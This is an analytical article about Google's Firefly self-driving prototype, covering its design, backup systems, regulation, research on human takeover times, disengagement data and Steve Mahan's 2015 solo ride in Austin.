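# Google's Firefly prototype and the car without a steering wheel

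## What Firefly was and how it was built

Firefly was a two-seat electric car that Google designed to drive itself, with no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal. Google unveiled the design in May 2014, put cars on public streets in Mountain View, California, and Austin, Texas, in 2015, and retired them in 2017. The car is best known for a trip on 20 October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through ordinary Austin traffic. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes this as the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. Google's self-driving car project became Waymo in December 2016.

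Firefly is a useful case for considering whether, when a machine does nearly all of a dangerous job, a person should stay on hand to take over the rest. Such a person is a human fallback, and passing control to them during a trip is a handoff. Google wanted a car that needed neither, which meant removing both the driver and the manual controls (the wheel and the two pedals). Either can be removed without the other. A car with a wheel can run driverless, meaning that nobody aboard has the job of driving. Firefly was designed without a wheel, but on public roads it nearly always carried a driver and a temporary wheel.

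### Google's cars before Firefly

Google began the project in 2009 with Toyota Priuses and later used Lexus SUVs. Engineers fitted these cars with a self-driving system, the sensors, computers and software that together do all the driving. Chris Urmson led the work for several years. *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Urmson, 2015) traces much of the approach to races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007, where teams learned the value of dense laser scanning and detailed digital maps.

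The software worked in four steps, which its lead engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, described in Nextgov's *Google's New Self-Driving Car Is About to Hit the Streets* (2015). It located the car on a map where staff had already marked lane widths, road curvature and traffic signals. It used lasers, radar and cameras to detect what was around the car. It then predicted what would happen next, and finally chose how to respond. Dolgov thought the last two steps made city driving "orders of magnitude more difficult" than highway driving.

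By the spring of 2014 these cars had covered 700,000 miles on public roads. Pritchard reported in *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014) that a safety driver, a trained employee ready to take over, sat behind the wheel for all of them. Most carmakers were working on driver assistance, in which the car does some of the steering and braking while the driver keeps watch. Urmson granted that this was the smaller technical step, but thought it had problems with drivers' attention and fading skills. Google had already turned against handoffs between car and driver because of a trial in which it lent Lexuses to its own employees.

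### The design

The new car started in 2013 as a model folded out of a post-it note. Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* describes an early sketch with a third seat facing backwards to encourage conversation. Riders preferred to face forward, which spared them motion sickness, and a storage bin replaced the seat. Neighbors called the finished shape the koala car or the gumdrop. The team's own nickname was "Firefly", though in 2015 the engineers still told reporters they just called it Prototype.

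The sparse cabin had two seats, with a console between them that held cup holders, window and door controls, a large black button marked GO and a red emergency stop button. A screen showed where the car was. Passengers could intervene only by ending the ride with the red button, and had no way to steer around an obstacle.

Starting from scratch also let the engineers put the sensors where they worked best. They mounted the laser unit and cameras in a dome on the roof, which gave them a longer view, and Waymo kept that dome on its later cars. Michigan Public (2014) reported, citing Urmson, that the version Google showed in 2014 had wipers on the dome but not on the windshield. Rain on the windshield would bother the passengers but would not affect the driving.

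The car's body was plastic over a tubular roll cage, according to Consumer Reports (2014). Google gave the car a foam front end and a flexible windshield to soften the impact on any pedestrian it hit, and capped its speed at 25 miles per hour. The battery gave it a range of about 100 miles.

### What takes the driver's place

In the Lexuses, the safety driver was the backup for every part of the system. If a computer crashed, or the mechanism that turned the wheels stopped responding, the driver could take the wheel and press the brake. Without that person, engineers have to find a separate substitute for each thing the driver could have done. Consumer Reports noted in 2014 that the new prototypes had backup steering and braking, which the Lexuses lacked. Firefly also had backup computing. Urmson told Nextgov that to take a person out of immediate control, "you have to put much more technology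 into the vehicle".

Google published little about how Firefly's backups worked, but Waymo has described the backups in its later cars more fully. Firefly's were probably similar in outline, since Waymo credits Firefly with developing the redundant systems that made Mahan's ride possible. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems* explains that in the later cars a second computer runs constantly in the background. When it detects that the main computer has failed, it takes over and brings the car to a safe stop instead of finishing the trip.

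To do that it needs working brakes and steering, either of which may have failed. So it has a complete second braking system that engages if the first one fails, and either system can stop the car alone. The steering has two drive motors with independent controllers and separate power supplies. The separate supplies matter because a single fault in a shared one could disable both motors.

Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) defines a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving within a set area and set conditions. After a failure, the system must also reach a safe stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", without needing a person to take over. At lower levels of automation, the safety design relies partly on a person.

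Backups of this kind handle parts that break in a way the car can detect. They help much less when every part is working but the software misjudges what it has found, for example by predicting that a cyclist who is about to turn will go straight. A second computer that only stops the car after a failure would not be triggered, because nothing has failed. A safety driver can, in principle, handle both problems. Without a safety driver, protection against misjudgments depends on how good the software already is and on driving slowly enough to limit the harm from mistakes.

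### From mock-up to fleet

The vehicle in the photographs of May 2014 was a mock-up without even real headlights, as Google admitted that December (Snyder, 2014, *Google's self-driving car takes a big step forward*). The team then built a series of partial prototypes to test single systems such as the steering, the brakes and the computers. On 22 December 2014 Google presented what it called "the first real build".

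Google also built the prototypes more slowly than planned. In its May 2014 announcement, *Just press go*, it described plans to build about a hundred, and it hoped to have that many on public roads within a year. A year later, it had assembled roughly 25 with Roush, a Detroit-area engineering firm, and not all of them were running. In its first monthly report, Google (2015) listed nine prototypes driving themselves on closed tracks at the start of June, compared with 23 Lexuses on public streets. Google (2015) gave its largest count that November in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes vehicle safety rules. It stated that it had made 50 prototypes within the past year and had certified them under federal standard No. 500.

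### Why 25 miles per hour mattered

That certification explains a good deal about the car. Manufacturers must certify that new vehicles for American roads meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. For an ordinary passenger car, these include crash tests, airbags and a foot-operated brake, and the brake requirement is awkward for a car without pedals. Standard No. 500 is far shorter and applies to low-speed vehicles, which have four wheels and a top speed above 20 and no higher than 25 miles per hour.

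NHTSA created the class with golf cars in mind. Residents of retirement communities were using them for errands, and some states had begun to allow faster versions on local streets. Under the old rules, any vehicle that could exceed 20 miles per hour counted as a passenger car and had to meet standards that were impracticable for one so small. For this class, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1998) replaced those standards with a list of required equipment: headlamps, stop lamps, taillamps, turn signals, reflectors, a parking brake, mirrors, a windshield, seat belts and an identification number. The list does not include a steering wheel or a brake pedal, but it does include rearview mirrors, so even a car with no driver had to have them.

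The agency dropped the crash tests because these vehicles were slow and because they worked in "relatively controlled operating environments". The first reason fits Firefly well enough, but the second fits less well, since Google meant to run the car in ordinary city traffic, on roads with limits of up to 35 miles per hour. Firefly had no airbags, and when a reporter asked whether anyone had crash-tested it, Urmson answered only that it met the company's own safety measures.

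Google gave other reasons for the low speed. Waymo's *A need for the right speed* (2015), published after a Mountain View police officer stopped one of the project's cars for driving 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, argues that a slower and simpler vehicle let the team concentrate on sensors and software. It adds that slow cars do less damage. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 35 mph carries about twice the energy of the same car at 25 mph (35² ÷ 25² = 1.96). Both reasons are sound, but the shorter list of standards required for certification, which neither reason covers, very likely played a part too. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's Self-Driving Bubble Cars Might Catch On* (2015) noted a drawback of the low speed, which was that testing such a car would teach Google little about the crash protection a full-speed vehicle needs.

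### California and the removable wheel

Federal standards govern how a company builds a vehicle, but states largely decide who may operate it. California and Texas differed sharply on this.

California legalized the testing of self-driving cars in 2012 and left the details to its Department of Motor Vehicles. The department filed its testing rules on 19 May 2014, eight days before Google unveiled the car, and they took effect on 16 September. The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* allows a company to test on public roads only with a test driver who is either driving the vehicle or watching its operation and "capable of taking over immediate physical control".

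The wording of California's rules doesn't mention a steering wheel or pedals, but Electronic Design's *California wants autonomous cars to have steering wheels* reports that Bernard Soriano, the official in charge of the rules, interpreted "immediate physical control" as requiring them. That reading is natural, since a person needs something to hold or press to take physical control of a car. The controls came back into the car because California required a driver who could take control.

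Google complied by fitting temporary controls. Urmson (2015), in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, announced that the cars would drive on Mountain View's streets that summer with safety drivers and "a removable steering wheel, accelerator pedal, and brake pedal". The rule probably disrupted Google's plans little, because the company had always intended to give its first test versions manual controls. The next step, a small public trial of cars without manual controls, was harder because it needed a second set of California rules, on use by the public. By November 2015 the department was nearly a year late in writing them.

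### What Texas law required

Texas had no such rules. When Google drove one of its earlier cars around Austin in February 2013, it did not ask any state or local agency for permission, and The Texas Tribune's *Self-Driving Car is Miles Ahead of Texas Laws* (2013) found that state law did not appear to address the technology. A bill to set minimum safety requirements, which Google opposed, failed in the spring of 2015, and the legislature was not due to meet again until 2017. By November 2015, four prototypes and four Lexuses were driving around Austin with employees in the driver's seat.

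Google believed that a car with only a button to start and stop it was already legal in Texas. State officials would not comment, but *Big Texas welcome for Google self-driving cars* (Weber and Pritchard, 2015) quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, calling Google's view "a reasonable interpretation". Austin's mayor welcomed the cars, but Weber and Pritchard obtained records showing that a Google lobbyist had drafted the mayor's talking points, so the welcome is poor evidence that the city had examined the matter itself.

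In October 2015, no Texas rule plainly forbade a car with no driver and no controls, and no Texas authority had approved one. Texas law defined a vehicle's operator as a person who drives it or has physical control of it, and "person" could include a company. But every operator needed a license, and applicants had to supply fingerprints, a photograph and a date of birth. The Transportation Policy Research Center's *How Does Texas Law Change the Legal Landscape for Automated Vehicles?* concludes that it was therefore unclear how anything other than a human could become a licensed operator. The state settled the point in 2017 with a law that treats the self-driving system as the licensed operator while it is engaged.

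## How people behaved when asked to supervise the car

Google's objection to handoffs came from watching its own employees. By the fall of 2012 the software drove well enough on freeways that the team lent Lexuses to volunteers from elsewhere in the company to try on their commutes. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the terms. Volunteers drove themselves to the freeway, merged, settled into a single lane and only then switched on the self-driving system. They signed forms promising to watch the road the whole time it was on and to be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew they would be on camera.

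All the volunteers told the team that their commute had become less stressful. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. The team also saw worrying behavior. One volunteer turned around and searched the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car was traveling at 65 mph. Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to "dip in and out of the task of driving".

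In June 2017, *Robot cars can’t count on people* (2017), a New York Times report reprinted by Arkansas Online, quoted two former Google engineers who remembered employees climbing into the back seat, and even out of an open window, while the car was moving. That October, Waymo showed reporters some of the films. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017), a Reuters report, described people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, called the footage "pretty scary" and said that such drivers had "lost contextual awareness", meaning they no longer knew what was happening around the car.

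The accounts differ on dates and speeds. According to Google's post, the trial began in the fall of 2012, while Waymo told Reuters that the films dated from 2013. Both can be true if the trial ran into 2013, and 56 mph may be only the top speed in the clips Waymo chose to show. Krafcik said that Google gave up on handoffs a couple of days after the napping incident, which was probably in 2013, the year the team folded its first paper model of Firefly.

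The trial is weak evidence. Google published no figures for how many people took part, how long they drove or what share of them stopped watching, so an outsider can't tell whether one volunteer napped or a dozen did. Drivers of ordinary cars also use phones and put on makeup, and the trial had no comparison group to show how much of this behavior the self-driving system caused. The volunteers all worked for Google, which may have made them more trusting of the system than the public. But they had signed a promise and knew about the cameras, so ordinary buyers might well have behaved worse. Neither Google nor Dave mentions a crash, so the trial provides evidence about attention but little about harm.

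### How long a handoff takes

Google's 2015 post cited two studies to argue that drivers can't recover quickly from inattention. In a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a federal study of August 2015, "some participants took up to 17 seconds".

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) is the federal study. Virginia Tech ran it for NHTSA, with one co-author from General Motors and one from Google. The 17-second figure is an average across 25 people, from an alert that gave them time to wait.

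Those 25 people each spent three half-hour sessions in an automated Lexus on a closed test track, at 45 mph, with a tablet computer to use as they liked. The car simulated Level 3 automation, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. Each session included one alert. One of the three alerts came in stages, beginning with a tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown timer. A spoken warning followed about 20 seconds later, and then two more urgent stages of ten seconds each. The car started braking in the last stage. On average people took control after 17.0 seconds, and all of them did so before the third stage. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people were following the instructions, which told them to get ready and showed how long they had.

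People responded very differently to the other two alerts, which were urgent. When the screen turned red and showed an instruction to switch off the system now, and the car began to brake, the same people took control in 2.3 seconds on average. With a box in the road ahead, they took 2.1 seconds.

Google's post gives no title for the study behind the five-to-eight-second range, so it is harder to judge what the researchers timed. One average from the federal study falls within that range. In an experiment with Level 2 automation, where the driver must keep watching the road, 25 people busy with tasks such as writing an email took an average of 6.3 seconds to respond to a yellow warning light. Adding a vibrating seat to the visual alerts cut the average to 1.3 seconds.

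Individuals also vary a great deal. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, who put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet a second (65 × 5,280 ÷ 3,600), which gives these distances:

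| What the time refers to | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert, box in the road (average) | 2.1 seconds | 200 feet |
| Range that Google took from Virginia Tech | 5 to 8 seconds | 480 to 760 feet |
| Staged alert with a countdown (average) | 17.0 seconds | 1,620 feet |
| Slowest response in the Southampton simulator | 25.7 seconds | 2,450 feet |

Google pointed out that a car at highway speed travels more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. That is correct, but the car was still driving itself during the countdown. A slow handoff is dangerous only if the self-driving system can't keep driving until the person is ready. Such distances are therefore best read as how far ahead the system must detect that it will need the person to take over. It can do this for the end of a mapped road, but much less often for a stalled truck around a bend.

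Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators, to find out why take-over times vary so much. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. Take-over times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so some drivers in those conditions are likely to be very slow, and a system designed around the average would not give them enough time.

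These studies measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, which a driver can do before understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies, which found that drivers with more warning took longer to act but handled the takeover better. The review concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. *Engaging with highly automated driving* (Louw, Merat and Jamson, 2014) compared automated with manual driving as a car approached a stationary vehicle. Drivers coming out of automation noticed the danger later and then swerved or braked more erratically. A two-second response to a red screen may therefore not mean that the driver is ready to take over safely.

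All of these times also apply only when something tells the driver to act. Blanco and colleagues tested what happens without that prompt. In a Level 2 experiment with 56 people, an experimenter secretly made the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with a task. With an alert, 1 of 54 drivers had to be told to take over. Without one, 23 of 49 did, and those who noticed on their own took 4.4 seconds on average. Because the researchers assigned the distracting tasks, the experiment didn't measure how often drivers would become distracted on their own. It did show that distracted drivers are a poor backup for mistakes the car hasn't detected, which backup computers and brakes don't catch either.

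### Why supervising is harder than driving

Psychologists had described the problem long before Google began its project. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated the routine work and left a person in charge of anything abnormal. She argued that this can make the person's job harder.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so they are badly suited to waiting for a rare fault. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing, which they build up by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once has only minimal information to work with. Skills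 also fade without practice, even though a person who takes over probably faces an unusual situation that demands more skill than normal.

Better automation makes all of this worse because the supervisor has less to do and fewer chances to practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training that person.

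Google's trial fits the parts about attention and awareness, but it provides no evidence about fading skills, because the volunteers were experienced drivers who still drove part of their commute by hand, and Google watched them for only weeks. Skill loss would come later, if such cars became common. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post that revisits Google's decision, describes a hypothetical car that asks for help once in 15,000 miles. Its owner would take the wheel less than once a year, perhaps 50 times in a lifetime, and each time in a situation the software had already failed to handle.

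Bainbridge also advised engineers to make a machine shut a process down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive. Where a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic whatever the expense, because no operator can react in time. Stopping a car on a 25 mph street causes fairly little danger or disruption, unlike stopping one in a freeway lane. Firefly, a slow city car designed to bring itself to a safe stop, therefore follows this advice much more closely than the freeway system the commuters tried, whether or not anyone at Google had read the paper.

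### Could better supervision work?

Google may have given up on supervision too early. Cameras recorded its volunteers, but Google doesn't describe anything that warned them when they looked away. It says in its post that it spent time "thinking about" features to keep drivers engaged, but it reports no test of one. Google could have made a more serious attempt by monitoring drivers and sounding an alarm, limiting the system to conditions where the car can foresee a handoff, or using trained safety drivers.

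Some experimental evidence supports monitoring drivers. In the 56-person experiment, Blanco and colleagues prompted some drivers after two seconds of looking away, others after seven seconds, and the rest not at all. The two-second group watched the road most during the study, but some drivers ignored the first, purely visual stage of the prompt and reacted only when the seat vibrated five seconds later. Average responses also slowed from 2.4 seconds in the first hour to 3.0 in the second and third. Louder or more frequent alarms could annoy drivers, who may then decide not to buy the system.

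Restricting the driving conditions helps mainly by making a long warning possible. With that much warning, the staged alert worked well, and all 25 people took over in time. The restriction does little to keep people attentive. Google's commuters were already limited to a single freeway lane, which may have made the job duller.

Driver-assistance systems sold to the public have a less encouraging record. Just Auto reported that US crash investigators blamed a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 on a truck driver who failed to yield and a Tesla driver who relied too heavily on the automation. They added that the car's design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. That last finding supports stricter monitoring of drivers as much as it counts against asking them to supervise. But drivers seem to relax even with modest automation. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*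 quotes a finding from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that after a month with adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed, drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones.

The same post quotes Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division and whose team trained people to intervene when a car made a mistake. Krikorian had used Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software for about three years when, during a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. His memory of the crash is hazy and one crash proves little, but it happened to someone who knew the handoff problem as well as almost anyone.

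Trained safety drivers are the best case for supervision. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton points out that the car's errors and the driver's errors are fairly independent, so one often catches what the other misses. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches nine in ten. Together they fail once in 100,000 miles. If boredom cuts the driver's success to one in two, they fail once in 20,000 miles, still half as often as the car alone. On these invented figures, even a driver who misses half the car's mistakes is worth having, as long as the driver doesn't cause new accidents.

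Templeton also accepts that safety drivers grow complacent as the car improves. He cites reports that test cars truly needed help as often as once every 13 miles at Uber and as rarely as once every 80,000 miles at Google. At an average of 30 mph, the Uber driver would wait 26 minutes, just under Bainbridge's half hour, and the Google driver about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A company can train and rotate a few hundred employees to manage complacency, but it can't do the same for the 1.1 million customers that *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* counts for Tesla's software.

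So Google had good reason to doubt that ordinary owners would supervise the car reliably, but that alone didn't justify removing the driver. In 2016 Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineer who studies how people work with automation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that human limitations and distraction were "real threats on the road", but that self-driving cars were "certainly not ready" for people to leave the driver's seat. Both can be true because even an unreliable supervisor catches some mistakes. If a driver catches half of a car's mistakes, removing the driver doubles the number that go uncaught, so engineers must also make the mistakes rarer or less harmful to keep the car as safe. Google could learn a lot about drivers from its commuters, but it needed road tests to find out how often the software needed a person to step in.

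## What road testing and Steve Mahan's solo ride showed

*Here's What it's Like Driving Behind a Google Self-Driving Car* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Google began driving Firefly on public streets in Mountain View in late June 2015. Google sent the first few prototypes to Austin around the start of September. In October it had 25, with 21 in Mountain View and four in Austin (Fortune, 2015). By the end of January 2016 it had 33, with 26 in Mountain View and seven in Austin. On all but one of the trips Google has disclosed, the car carried a safety driver and had its removable controls fitted. Google was also testing 22 Lexuses, and the whole fleet drove itself 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week.

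In Austin, Google tested the software on streets that were new to it. Staff first mapped the area by driving it manually. Most of Austin's traffic lights are horizontal, and they are dimmer than those in Mountain View, so the team had to collect new examples and recalibrate the sensors.

The cars still needed help there that fall. The Texas Tribune's *Here's What it's Like to Ride in a Google Self-driving Car* (2015) describes a 15-minute trip in a Lexus on 30 September, three weeks before Mahan's ride. Ninety seconds in, a screen flashed red and showed "computer_problem", an alarm sounded and the safety driver gripped the wheel. The reporter could see nothing wrong in the street. The car handed back control once more during the trip. It also braked hard near a stop sign, apparently because the software registered a car in the next lane as too close.

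In Mountain View, the prototype's low speed caused a different problem. On 12 November 2015, a police officer saw traffic backing up behind one that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, and stopped it. The Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* reports that the person aboard took the controls and pulled over, and that the officer gave no ticket. A car without a safety driver would have to detect for itself that a police officer wanted it to stop, and find somewhere to pull over.

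### How often safety drivers stepped in

California required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements each year. In these reports, a disengagement is a switch to manual driving because the car detects a failure or the safety driver has to act to keep the car safe. Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove themselves 424,331 miles on the state's public roads. The cars detected a failure and handed over control 272 times, and safety drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times.

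Most detected failures are problems that backup systems exist to handle. In its report for the following year, Waymo (2016) lists the main triggers as a lost connection between the main and backup computers, odd readings from the sensors that track acceleration and position, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering or brakes. The drivers responded to these alerts in 0.84 seconds on average, according to *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016). The volunteers in the federal study took more than two seconds even with urgent alerts, but Google's drivers were trained, and the one in Austin kept his hands just off the wheel.

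With no driver aboard, the car would have to deal with each of these failures by stopping safely. In Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith responded to the 2016 figures by asking whether the system could have pulled over by itself when it handed control to the driver. Disengagement counts can't show this, because the driver took the wheel each time.

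The 69 safety takeovers are more worrying for a car like Firefly, since they include cases where every part was working and the software misjudged the situation. After each one, Google replayed the scene in a simulator, which predicted what the car and other road users would have done if the driver had not taken over. The car hit something in 13 of the replays. Google called these simulated contacts and judged its car at fault in ten of them, while reckless drivers caused the other three. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones.

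*Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, a Guardian article reposted by Consumer Watchdog, quotes Google's admission that it had found behavior in the remaining 56 takeovers that could cause a collision elsewhere. The problems included how the car perceived traffic lights and yielded to pedestrians and cyclists.

### Was the software improving?

Urmson found the trend encouraging. Only five of the 13 simulated contacts, he wrote, came in the 370,000 miles that the cars drove from January to November 2015. The other eight must therefore have come in roughly 54,000 miles at the end of 2014. Harris gives a count of nine for the next reporting year, which allows a comparison of all three periods:

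| Period | Self-driven miles in California | Simulated contacts | Miles per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | about 54,000 | 8 | 6,800 |
| January to November 2015 | about 370,000 | 5 | 74,000 |
| December 2015 to November 2016 | 635,868 | 9 | 70,700 |

The rate of contacts fell about elevenfold between 2014 and 2015, then stayed roughly flat. Nearly all of the improvement had happened by early 2015, although the drop from 13 contacts in one report to nine in the next, while mileage rose 50 percent, makes 2016 look like a year of steady progress. Counts of five and nine are too small to show whether the rate rose or fell slightly after early 2015. Urmson had also warned that the rate might rise as Google took the cars into denser traffic and worse weather, so a flat rate could mean that the software improved while driving conditions got harder.

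Waymo's overall disengagement rate fell by 75 percent in 2016, from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles, and Waymo (2017) presented the report as one sign of progress. The rate of detected failures fell by 89 percent, but the rate at which drivers took over for safety fell by only 19 percent, from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles. Of the 124 disengagements that year, 30 were for an unwanted maneuver, 20 for a perception error and six for a wrong prediction of what someone else would do.

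These figures describe Firefly only loosely. They combine the prototypes with the Lexuses, which also drove on faster roads, and no prototype drove on a public street during the first nine months covered by the first report. They leave out Austin. They also depend on Google's judgment, because its drivers took manual control many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and the company decided which takeovers the rule covered. Each simulated contact depends on a guess about how other people would have reacted, such as whether another driver would have swerved out of the way.

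Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, read the first report as proof that the car needed a driver. John Simpson, who ran its privacy project, asked how Google could propose a car with no wheel, brakes or driver after 272 failures and 69 interventions. Urmson answered that the report showed the value of a safety driver "while testing", which Google had always believed in. He said ordinary motorists would still be bad at the job.

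Simpson was right about the cars as they stood in 2015. Google's replays imply 13 more collisions if the safety drivers had been removed and nothing else had changed. But Google was not proposing to sell that software, and Simpson's total gives the same weight to a broken wire that a backup might have handled as to a pedestrian the car failed to yield to. Removing the driver depended on the rate of dangerous misjudgments. At one simulated contact per 74,000 miles, a motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every six years, and a fleet covering 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week would have one every five to seven weeks.

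### The collision with a bus

Safety drivers didn't prevent every accident. Korosec had counted 17 accidents involving Google's cars by January 2016, none of them Google's fault. On 14 February a self-driving Lexus hit a city bus in Mountain View, and Google accepted part of the blame.

Several weeks before the collision, Google had started teaching its cars to keep to the right edge of a wide lane before a right turn, as people do, so that other traffic could pass. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) describes how the Lexus did this on El Camino Real, found sandbags around a storm drain in its path and stopped. It let some vehicles pass, then angled back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus going 15 mph. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield.

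The safety driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to yield. Templeton argues that a driver is useful because people and software tend to make different mistakes, but here they made the same one. Engineers had taught the car to behave like a considerate human driver, so the person supervising it saw no reason to step in. Still, according to Google's replays, drivers prevented 22 contacts over the two reporting periods, which suggests that they and the software did not often make the same error. Google ran thousands of variations of the incident in its simulator and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

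### Mahan's ride

Steve Mahan, who once ran the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, had driven for 35 years before he lost his sight. He had known the project since 2011. In 2012 he sat in the driver's seat of one of Google's Priuses for a trip around town that included a stop for tacos, with the engineer Nathaniel Fairfield as test driver and a police escort. In 2014 he rode again, this time in a closed parking lot.

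In early 2015 the cars were running for longer and longer without anyone intervening, which Fairfield took as a sign that they were nearly ready to go without a driver. *Blind man sets out alone in Google's driverless car* (2016), a Washington Post story reprinted by The Peninsula, reports that the company then spent six months examining the car's performance before it let Mahan ride alone. In September Fairfield called Mahan and invited him to Austin.

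The ride took place on the morning of Tuesday, 20 October 2015, and began with both men in the car. KERA News' *Ghost Ride*, which draws on an interview with Mahan, says that they stopped at a place chosen in advance, where Fairfield got out and Mahan went on alone. Fairfield watched from the sidewalk as the car drove off with its windows open and Mahan chuckling inside. InsideHook reports that the ride lasted ten minutes.

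Waymo describes the route as running from a park to a doctor's office through ordinary neighborhoods. The car dealt with four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian pushing a stroller. It turned left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow and edged over for other vehicles on narrow streets. Fairfield also mentions a couple on unicycles and a car going the wrong way, but only as examples of what the software was ready for.

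Mahan could press the red stop button, but he couldn't see a hazard in time to use it. A skeptic could have suspected a sighted passenger of quietly supervising the car. Mahan told the Austin radio station KUT that he was anxious only in the sense that he badly wanted to be alone in the car.

Google waited nearly 14 months to announce the ride. It did so on 13 December 2016, the day the project became Waymo, with a video and several interviews. Austin's mayor, Steve Adler, compared the city to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew. Templeton, who had worked on the project, suggested in Robohub's *Google car is now Waymo* (2016) that the company may have wanted to respond to the publicity Uber and the startup nuTonomy were getting for offering rides to the public.

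The delay let Google choose whether and how to tell the story. Texas didn't require companies to report tests, so a ride that ended early with the car stopped at the curb might never have become public. Waymo's accounts don't mention how many times the car had driven the route beforehand, whether another vehicle followed it, or whether staff could have stopped it by radio. They also include no log of its speed or of any faults it detected. A remote stop would matter most, because a person outside the car who could stop it would still be a human fallback, though a limited one.

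### Was it the first?

Cars had driven on public roads with an empty driver's seat before. A modified Prius crossed the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge that way in September 2008, but CBS News' *Robotic Prius Takes Itself For A Spin* describes it traveling in a motorcade with a police escort and a camera crew.

A stronger rival came from VisLab, a research group in Parma, Italy. On 12 July 2013 its car drove a route of rural, freeway and city roads that were open to traffic. VisLab's *Proud Car Test 2013* calls this the first time a car had done so with nobody in the driver's seat. *Vislab does successful test on real streets*, a blog post, points out that the video shows a safety driver in that seat at all times. It adds that a passenger had an emergency brake and a following car had a remote shutoff, so people could have stopped the car even if the seat was empty for part of the route.

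Google's claim therefore holds up if "driverless" means that nobody aboard could take over, and if the drive has to be in normal traffic without an escort. If Mahan's car in Austin had a remote shutoff, the difference from Parma would be smaller, but the lack of a steering wheel and pedals would still set his car apart. Waymo (2023) makes a looser claim, that Mahan was the first passenger of a self-driving car that had "no human driver behind the wheel", which makes the comparison with Parma relevant.

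It is also unclear whether a Google employee rode alone in the car before Mahan did. The Peninsula and Templeton both describe his ride as the first solo trip by someone from outside Google, which leaves open the possibility of an earlier one by an employee. But when Waymo retired Firefly in 2017, it captioned a photograph of Mahan's ride as the "first and only" fully self-driving trip that a Firefly had made on public roads with its controls removed.

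The caption is the more reliable source because it comes from the company and is more specific. If it is right, any employee who rode alone did so on private ground or in a car that still had its controls, and Google never repeated the ride in a Firefly.

### How much one ride can prove

Firefly could not exceed 25 mph, so it covered at most about 4.2 miles in the ten-minute ride (25 × 10 ÷ 60), and probably less because of the stops. Google's first report listed 13 simulated contacts in 424,331 miles, or about one every 32,600 miles. If the same rate applied in Austin, the chance of a contact during the ride was about 1 in 7,800 (4.2 ÷ 32,600). At the lower 2015 rate, it was about 1 in 18,000.

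An uneventful trip was thus almost certain, so it provides very little evidence of how safe the car was. A car a hundred times worse, with a contact every 326 miles, would still have completed Mahan's ride without one about 99 times in 100. By a statistical rule of thumb, after a stretch of driving with no collisions, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than three per stretch. For 4.2 miles, that rules out only cars that hit something more often than once every 1.4 miles. To show by this method that Firefly had no more than one contact per 32,600 miles, Google would have needed about 98,000 miles without one, or more than 23,000 such rides.

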